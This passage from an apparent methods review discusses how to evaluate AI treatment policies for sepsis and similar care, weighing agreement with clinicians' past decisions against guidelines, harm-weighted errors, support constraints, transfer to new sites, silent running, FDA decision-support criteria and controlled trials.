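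The 95% adherence rate comes from only 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The team also chose varied and difficult cases, so the figure does not describe ordinary patients. More importantly, the physicians reviewed Claude's own recommendations but not its verdicts on the other program, so the study does not show how accurate those verdicts were.

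Lu and colleagues also found that patients whose care matched the final recommendation needed a breathing tube less often. The largest difference rests on only 17 patients whose care differed from a recommendation for nasal oxygen. It may also be confounded in the same way as other links between agreement and outcome, so it cannot validate the judge.

To measure the judge's accuracy, clinicians should label a sample of recommendations without seeing its verdicts. The sample must include recommendations that the judge passed, because any violations it missed are among those. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations break a guideline rule, and the judge flags 60 of those along with 18 of the 900 sound ones. It agrees with the clinicians on 94.2% of the recommendations but misses 40% of the violations. Even a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 90%, because 900 of the recommendations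 are sound.

The judge's errors also distort the adherence rate. It flags 78 recommendations, so it reports 92.2% adherence when the true figure is 90%. If its error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them:

true violation rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.078 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02) = 10%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new plans. Those rates might differ if, for instance, the judge is more lenient towards plans in its own style, so a model should not be the only judge of its own advice.

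To test the judge more directly, an analyst can take a sound plan and delete the antibiotics, change a MAP threshold from 65 to 75, or add a condition to the patient's notes that makes the treatment unsafe. The verdict should change after each of these edits, but not when the analyst only rewords the plan. Running the judge several times on the same plan shows how much its verdicts vary by chance.

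These tests need to be repeated because both guidelines and models change. Keikes and colleagues suggested regularly testing Watson on a fixed set of patients, so that doctors would know if its advice had changed for some group of patients. The same could work for a judge, as long as clinicians update the correct answers whenever the guideline changes.

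## Deciding whether agreement with past practice is evidence of safety

A policy's high rate of agreement with doctors' past decisions seems reassuring if most of their patients survived. The strength of this evidence of safety depends on what the records can show about each treatment and on how good past care was.

### The case for staying close to practice

Common treatments have known consequences. If clinicians gave a dose to 300 similar patients and it caused a fatal reaction in one patient in twenty, the records would contain about 15 such deaths. If they gave it to only six patients, there would be a 74% chance that the records contained none.

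Nobody can evaluate rare treatments from records without assuming something about their effects. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much evaluations depend on that assumption. They used ICU-Sepsis, the patient model in which Gross verified a policy. The model's builders estimated the results of a treatment in a given state only if clinicians had given it there more than 20 times. That covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, or about three treatments per state. By default, the model gives every rarer treatment the average results of the common ones. The software also has a setting in which every rare treatment kills the patient.

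| Policy | Survival if rare treatments work like the average common one | Survival if rare treatments always kill |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among all treatments | 78.0% | 0.8% |
| Clinicians | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| Learned policy, unrestricted | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Same learning method, common treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Best possible policy using common treatments only | 87.5% | 87.5% |

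Under the default, choosing treatments at random looks as safe as following intensive care doctors' decisions. The default also helps explain why the worst possible policy in Gross's analysis left 63.3% of patients alive, because it prevents any rare treatment from doing worse than the average common one. The pessimistic setting is just as unrealistic, since clinicians in the model give at least one rare treatment to 48% of patients, and not all of those patients died from it.

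Alif and colleagues therefore count one policy as better than another only if its worst case beats the other's best case. Among comparisons where at least one policy might use a rare treatment, only 6.6% met this standard. Assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit over common ones raises the share to 46.3%, but it also rules out the discoveries that people hope a learned policy will make. If rare treatments may have even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, the share drops to 24.9%.

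Clinicians also act on information that never reaches the database. The doctors of the woman recovering from bypass surgery knew that she had fluid in her lungs, but the policy recommended restarting her treatment without that information. This is a good reason to defer to the doctor at the bedside, but a weaker reason to copy the records. In the earlier example of mottled skin, a policy that copies the most common choice would recommend the drug for all 300 moderately ill patients, including the 100 whom doctors left untreated, because it lacks the observation that guided the doctors.

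### Restricting a policy to supported actions

As a precaution, developers can restrict a policy to treatments that clinicians gave to similar patients. This is a looser requirement than agreement with clinicians' decisions. In a large dataset, a treatment that clinicians chose 20% of the time still has many recorded cases, but a policy that always recommends it agrees with them only 20% of the time.

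In the table, the restricted policies have the same survival under both assumptions because they never use treatments whose effects had to be assumed. The best restricted policy still improves on clinicians' decisions, with 87.5% survival compared with 78.2%. These figures depend on how well the model describes the common treatments. Alif and colleagues checked their method on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. None of the 152,237 comparisons that met their standard was wrong when they supplied the exact effects of common treatments, but about one in ten was wrong when they estimated those effects from simulated records. Real records also contain confounding, which restricting the choice of treatments does not remove.

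Defining support as a minimum probability under the clinician policy can fail, as *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows. A program has to estimate these probabilities, so it may give 5% to a treatment that no similar patient received, and a learning algorithm can exploit the error.

Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and 90% of them survive, while the other half are severely ill and 50% survive. A policy copies the doctors for mild cases, but for severe cases it recommends a treatment that none of those patients received. Weighted importance sampling gives every severe case a weight of zero, so the policy's estimated survival is 90%, although nobody knows how the severely ill half would fare under it. Testing on held-out patients doesn't expose the problem, because the severe cases get zero weight there too.

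Liu and colleagues instead allow only treatments that appear in the records of nearby patients. They compared the two definitions over a series of states in sepsis records. The permitted treatments often differed, and neither definition was always stricter.

Another approach requires evidence for each departure from practice. In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) sample many models of how patients might respond, all plausible given the records. In each model, they compare the treatment that looks best with the clinicians' usual one. The policy departs from usual care only if the share of models in which the new treatment is no better falls below a preset limit. With 200 models and a limit of 5%, the new treatment must be better in at least 191.

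Where nearly all doctors follow one standard, the records contain little evidence about alternatives, the models' estimates for them differ, and the policy keeps to the standard. Where doctors differ, the records allow more comparisons and the policy departs more often. But the limit on the chance of no improvement applies to each departure separately. If a policy departs in 200 states, each with a 4% chance that the new treatment is no better, about eight of those departures probably bring no improvement. The test also can't detect confounding, because every model comes from the same records. With enough patients, the models can all produce the same wrong answer.

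A restricted policy also needs to be compared with one trained without the restriction and with pure imitation of clinicians. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) makes both comparisons for children on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The first shows how much the restriction helps or hurts, and the second shows whether learning from rewards added anything. Pure imitation is hard to beat on agreement here because clinicians mostly left the machine's settings unchanged.

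### Single decisions and whole courses of treatment

Yan and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that clinicians' individual decisions are often safe but don't necessarily form the best long-term strategy, because doctors may use rules of thumb, pursue short-term goals and make limited use of a patient's history. On this view, a policy should choose from the decisions clinicians make but combine them differently.

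Their method also keeps the patient's predicted condition within the range found in the records. Without that second restriction, a series of individually common choices can lead to a very unusual result. Many patients get 500 mL of fluid in at least one four-hour step, but a patient who gets that much in all 18 steps receives nine litres.

In Yan and colleagues' results, the policy that agreed with clinicians most often (90.9%) had an estimated mortality of 5.5%. Their preferred policy agreed 54.9% of the time and had an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for standard care. A 78% reduction in deaths from rearranging familiar doses is hard to believe, so these figures are weak evidence that the preferred policy is better. But they show that agreement rates and mortality estimates from the same study can rank policies in opposite orders.

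The study did not test the premise that clinicians' individual decisions are safe. The hazard scenarios provide some evidence against it, because clinicians gave little or no treatment at about half of the decision points with very low blood pressure, though some may have had good reasons.

### The case against past practice as a standard

Past care often falls short of guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes American hospitals' performance on SEP-1, the national quality measure for early sepsis care, as modest. A policy that copied those hospitals would copy their delays and omissions. Some departures are justified, however, and the same review notes that the evidence for certain required elements is limited. The rate of non-compliance therefore overstates the rate of bad care by an unknown amount.

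Practice also varies for reasons that have little to do with a patient's physiology. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a study of patients who died in intensive care, in which the share whose doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. Unless the database records that decision, a withdrawal looks like a doctor giving less vasopressor as the patient gets sicker, and a policy can learn to do the same.

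Ren and Liao trained two policies on MIMIC-III and compared how closely they matched clinicians' decisions. The closer-matching policy had a mean squared dose error of 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other, and a slightly higher estimated value. Ren and Liao then raised only the lactate values in the test patients' data. The policy that matched clinicians less closely increased its overall treatment intensity (fluid and vasopressor combined) by about 10%. The closer-matching policy reduced it by about 15%, then partly reversed that reduction at extreme lactate values.

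Both standard measures would have led Ren and Liao to choose the policy that responded worse to a sign of danger. They attribute the error to end-of-life care. This is plausible but unproven, because they had no labels for patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn and so couldn't retrain without those patients to see whether the error disappeared. The policy that matched doctors' decisions more closely also received earlier doses as inputs, and raising lactate while keeping those doses fixed may create histories that no real patient has.

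Trials sometimes overturn accepted treatments. Many doctors gave starch solutions to patients with sepsis until large trials tested them. In the Scandinavian 6S trial, published in 2012, 51% of patients who received starch had died after 90 days, compared with 43% of those who received a salt solution. A policy trained on earlier records from a hospital where doctors favoured starch could have matched their decisions perfectly and still recommended a harmful fluid. Other checks might also have missed the harm, since many experts considered starch acceptable, but that is a reason to run trials rather than to rely on agreement with past practice.

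Copying also preserves unequal treatment. Suppose two groups of patients are the same size and have the same need for a drug, but doctors give it to 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A policy that copies the doctors perfectly keeps that gap. A policy that gives the drug to 60% of both groups must disagree with doctors on at least 20% of the second group, so its overall agreement rate can't exceed 90%. If agreement is the measure of safety, the second policy is rated less safe because it corrects the inequality.

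The inequality can also reinforce itself. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, giving a group fewer resources can reduce its observed benefit, which then seems to justify giving it fewer still. Reviewers can look for this inequality by comparing recommendations for groups with similar needs, but this works only if the records measure need equally well in each group.

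Finally, a policy that always agrees with clinicians cannot improve their decisions, and one that agrees 98% of the time can improve only the other 2%. But doctors often disagree, so a policy that always recommends the usual treatment could prevent some unusual choices that are mistakes. It would also discourage unusual choices that doctors make for good reasons.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* suggests a more sensible limit than a fixed agreement rate. It compares how much the policy disagrees with the average clinician to how much clinicians disagree with one another. A policy within that range differs from average practice no more than individual clinicians do, though those clinicians may be wrong.

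### Imitation and evidence

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives the general argument behind several of these objections. A patient wants the treatment with the highest expected *utility*, a number that combines everything the patient cares about, including survival and side effects. Imitation has a different aim, which is to make the policy's probabilities as close as possible to the clinicians':

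treatment: choose the π with the highest average utility

imitation: choose the π with the smallest KL divergence from π₀

Training a policy to imitate doctors does not account for whether their treatments help patients. If doctors in some community prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol, purely on the basis of cholesterol levels, a perfect imitator would do the same whether or not their patients had fewer heart attacks. Imitation can pass on good evidence if the doctors used it, but it provides no way to distinguish their well-founded habits from the others.

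Weisenthal doesn't reject imitation altogether, because departing from standard practice can cause problems of its own. The two aims can be combined:

choose the π with the highest value of (average utility − λ × distance from the clinicians' policy)

Here λ sets how heavily to penalize departures from usual practice. Suppose the usual treatment has an expected utility of 70 and an alternative has 74, at a distance of 1 from usual practice. With λ = 3 the alternative scores 71, which is better than the usual treatment, but with λ = 5 it scores 69, which is worse. The data don't determine the right λ. Weisenthal suggests that doctors set it implicitly, for example when they go against common practice for a patient who wants to avoid side effects above all else.

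The argument also applies to language models, which learn largely by imitating text. Weisenthal warns against training them to imitate medical notes. To choose treatments well, a model would need evidence about what treatments do, and getting that evidence requires either experiments on patients or strong assumptions about records. Medical research already faces these problems, and a language model would still face them even if its advice were more fluent.

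### Weighting disagreements by harm

An agreement rate counts a fatal mistake and a trivial difference in dose equally. An analyst can weight them by their consequences instead:

expected extra deaths = sum over all disagreements of the added risk of death

In an invented test, two policies each make 10,000 recommendations, all for different patients.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98% | 85% |
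| Disagreements | 200 | 1,500 |
| Harmless disagreements | 160 | 1,450 |
| Harmful disagreements | 40 | 50 |
| Added risk of death in each harmful one | 25 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Expected extra deaths | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | 50 × 0.02 = 1 |

Policy A agrees with clinicians far more often than Policy B but is ten times as dangerous. Policy A might harmfully recommend withholding a vasopressor in severe shock, while Policy B's harmful recommendations might be to give slightly too much fluid. Removing Policy A's 40 dangerous errors would raise its agreement rate by at most 0.4 points, to 98.4%.

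The result depends on the weights, and some weights favour the policy with higher agreement. If each of Policy B's 1,450 disagreements that look harmless raised the risk of death by 0.62 percentage points, together they would cause nine more deaths, and the two policies would be equally dangerous. No reviewer could detect an effect that small by reading cases. This is a reason to prefer fewer departures from practice when their effects are unknown. An analyst should therefore calculate the total with several plausible weights, including a small one for disagreements that look harmless.

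The formula also gives agreement a weight of zero. If the clinician's own choice was dangerous, a policy that repeats it adds no deaths by this count, but it doesn't prevent any either. Departures that help patients should count as negative numbers in the sum, though estimating their benefit from records reintroduces confounding.

### Guidelines under the same test

Guidelines have a large advantage over past practice because their best recommendations rest on randomised trials. This advantage disappears where the evidence is weak. Most of a guideline's recommendations can be conditional, as in the sepsis guideline, and a policy that follows a weak recommendation perfectly has only weak evidence in its favour. Guidelines also go out of date, as the lower blood-pressure target for older patients shows.

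Even a recommendation based on good trials can fail some patients. Weisenthal's example is a rule to offer a statin to anyone whose risk of heart attack or stroke exceeds a cut-off such as 10%. The rule is based only on the patient's risk, but the benefit also depends on how well the drug works for that patient. Suppose two patients each have a 12% risk, and a statin would cut it by a quarter in one and a tenth in the other. It would prevent three events per 100 patients like the first, but only 1.2 per 100 like the second. The rule would still offer both patients a statin. It also doesn't account for how much each would mind muscle pain or other side effects.

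Agreement with guidelines is harder to interpret for patients with several diseases, because guidelines usually address one condition at a time and following each of them can produce a combination of treatments that no trial has tested. A patient with sepsis and heart failure, for example, may need fluid for the sepsis but less fluid for the heart failure. If a policy departs from the sepsis guideline for this patient, the departure could be a justified exception or a serious mistake, and the adherence rate would be the same in either case.

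Guidelines and clinicians' past decisions fail in different ways, so they are more useful together. A strong recommendation based on trials should outweigh a contrary habit among clinicians. If the recommendation is weak or there is none, wide use by clinicians at least shows that a treatment isn't obviously disastrous.

### What an agreement rate contributes to the evidence

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, from September 2026, arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six rungs. Higher rungs depend on lower ones but don't replace them.

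| Rung | Question | Example for a sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem medically faithful? | Do the records show the dose given, or only the dose ordered? |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | How often did clinicians give the recommended treatments? |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with effective sample sizes |
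| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Hazard scenarios, subgroups, different rewards |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent running, then a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Outcomes, overrides and changes in patients after launch |

Agreement with clinicians mainly provides evidence for the second rung. A policy that often recommends what clinicians did has more recorded outcomes behind it, so a later estimate of its value will be more reliable, though that estimate may still turn out to be poor. The paper proposing the ladder makes the same point about algorithms that stay close to the data, whose caution is no "certificate of clinical safety". The ladder is a proposal based on a selective review of the literature, and nobody has tested whether policies that reach its higher rungs do better than others.

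Before testing starts, developers should write down what the policy must achieve and what results would disqualify it. If they set a limit on dangerous recommendations, they need a sample large enough to test it. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 different patients with no dangerous recommendations among them.

Hazard limits also have to be checked separately from averages, so that good results elsewhere can't offset a dangerous recommendation. For the same reason, the ladder's author argues that developers should not represent absolute prohibitions only as large negative rewards. On the AI Clinician's reward scale, the 30-point penalty that Festor and colleagues tried is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. A policy would still choose the dangerous action if the action's estimated survival benefit were larger than that, whether or not the estimate was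 correct.

The limits should apply separately to each important group of patients. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that a policy with good average results can concentrate harm in certain subgroups. Patients with complex cases should be one of these groups, because the sepsis program lost its advantage in such cases.

### Testing at a new site

A policy that agrees with doctors at one hospital may simply have learned that hospital's habits. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace this problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on outside data. They argue that one should expect such failures even from carefully trained models, because some differences between sites arise from how hospitals generate clinical data.

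Some differences between hospitals are easier to correct for than others. If the new hospital has more elderly patients, an analyst can give elderly patients more weight in the old data. But if it gives antibiotics sooner, the same dose of fluid may have a different effect, which reweighting patients won't reveal. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* recommends retraining the policy or formally analyzing transfer in that case. If retraining isn't possible, it recommends using the policy only for patients for whom trial evidence is strong.

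A policy's decisions also affect the condition of its patients at later decisions. If it gives less fluid than doctors did, its patients will soon have had less fluid than almost anyone in the records. *The Evidence Ladder* therefore treats distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested. This is a better use of an agreement rate than scoring safety, because low agreement then leads to more testing instead of counting as failure.

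Moving a policy from intensive care to the emergency department would be a severe test. Patients there may have had no fluid yet and few laboratory results, whereas the policy Gross examined relied heavily on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Ren and Liao cite recent work that found problems when researchers applied policies trained in intensive care to new clinical settings.

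The paper's own test was an easy one because it used MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital as the training data. Even so, the policy that matched clinicians' decisions more closely did worse. It recommended less vasopressor when low blood pressure came with a fast heart rate and high lactate than when low blood pressure occurred alone.

The clearest test uses the finished policy unchanged. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) instead reports a test of an adapted policy on 571 patients at an independent site. The researchers trained a language model on MIMIC-III to propose treatments and kept it unchanged, but they used local data to fit the parts that choose among its proposals, and limited the choice to five vasopressor levels. This test can show whether a hospital could adapt the system to its own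 patients. A hospital that wants to install a policy without local training would need a test of the unchanged policy.

### Silent running

In silent running, the policy receives live data and makes recommendations, but nobody treating the patients sees them. HemaGuide's trial in Heidelberg was similar in that the tumour board decided without seeing the program's advice.

Running a policy silently on live data can reveal faults that a test on stored records would miss. For example, a record may list a laboratory value under the time the nurse drew the blood, even though the result arrived an hour later. A policy tested on that record would use the value before it was available at the bedside. Silent running also lets researchers ask doctors on the same day why they chose differently from the policy. The reason may be that the family had declined further treatment or that the patient's skin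 was mottled, which nobody could recover from a database years later.

Like a test on records, silent running cannot show how patients would respond to the policy's treatments. It also cannot show how doctors would react to the advice.

### Whether clinicians can review the basis

Once doctors see the recommendations, they need to be able to check the reasons for them. Under a 2016 US law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these criteria.

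The agency recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language:

- which clinicians and patients it is for
- what data it needs
- how it produces recommendations, and from what data
- what clinical studies found

The software should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. Telling a doctor that other doctors usually give this dose explains little unless the doctor also knows which patients received it and how the software matched them to this one.

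A sepsis policy that sets vasopressor doses would probably fail the fourth criterion even if it came with a good explanation of its recommendations. The FDA's view is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which increases when people have to act quickly. By contrast, its examples of software that can fall outside device regulation include a program that suggests several options for intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests.

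The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA previously attached the time limit to the third criterion. The agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical, so the status of a policy that advises every four hours is less certain.

Its data could determine whether it counts as a device under the first criterion. Software that analyses a continuous signal, such as a blood-pressure waveform, remains a device, while separate routine readings generally don't count as such a signal. The guidance is not binding, and it is about which software the FDA regulates as a device, so falling outside that definition doesn't mean the software has passed a safety test.

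### A controlled trial

A controlled trial compares patients whose doctors receive the policy's recommendations with patients whose doctors don't. Doctors will accept some recommendations, change others and ignore the rest, so the trial tests the doctors and the policy together. Investigators should record each override and the reason for it.

High agreement means such a trial needs more patients. Suppose that 20% of patients normally die, and the policy would change treatment for only 15% of them, reducing their mortality by 5 percentage points. Overall mortality would fall by 0.75 points, and a trial would need about 44,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If researchers randomised only patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagreed, and mortality among them fell from 20% to 15%, about 900 per group would be enough. The doctors would have to consider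 both treatments acceptable, and expert review and the permitted set can help establish this.

Monitoring has to continue after the trial, because patients, staffing and standards of care change. *The Evidence Ladder* calls for tracking recommendations, outcomes, subgroups and overrides, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if they shift. The agreement rate is much less informative at this stage, because agreement rises as doctors begin to follow the policy, whether or not its advice is good. Their decisions also enter the records that developers will use to train the next version.
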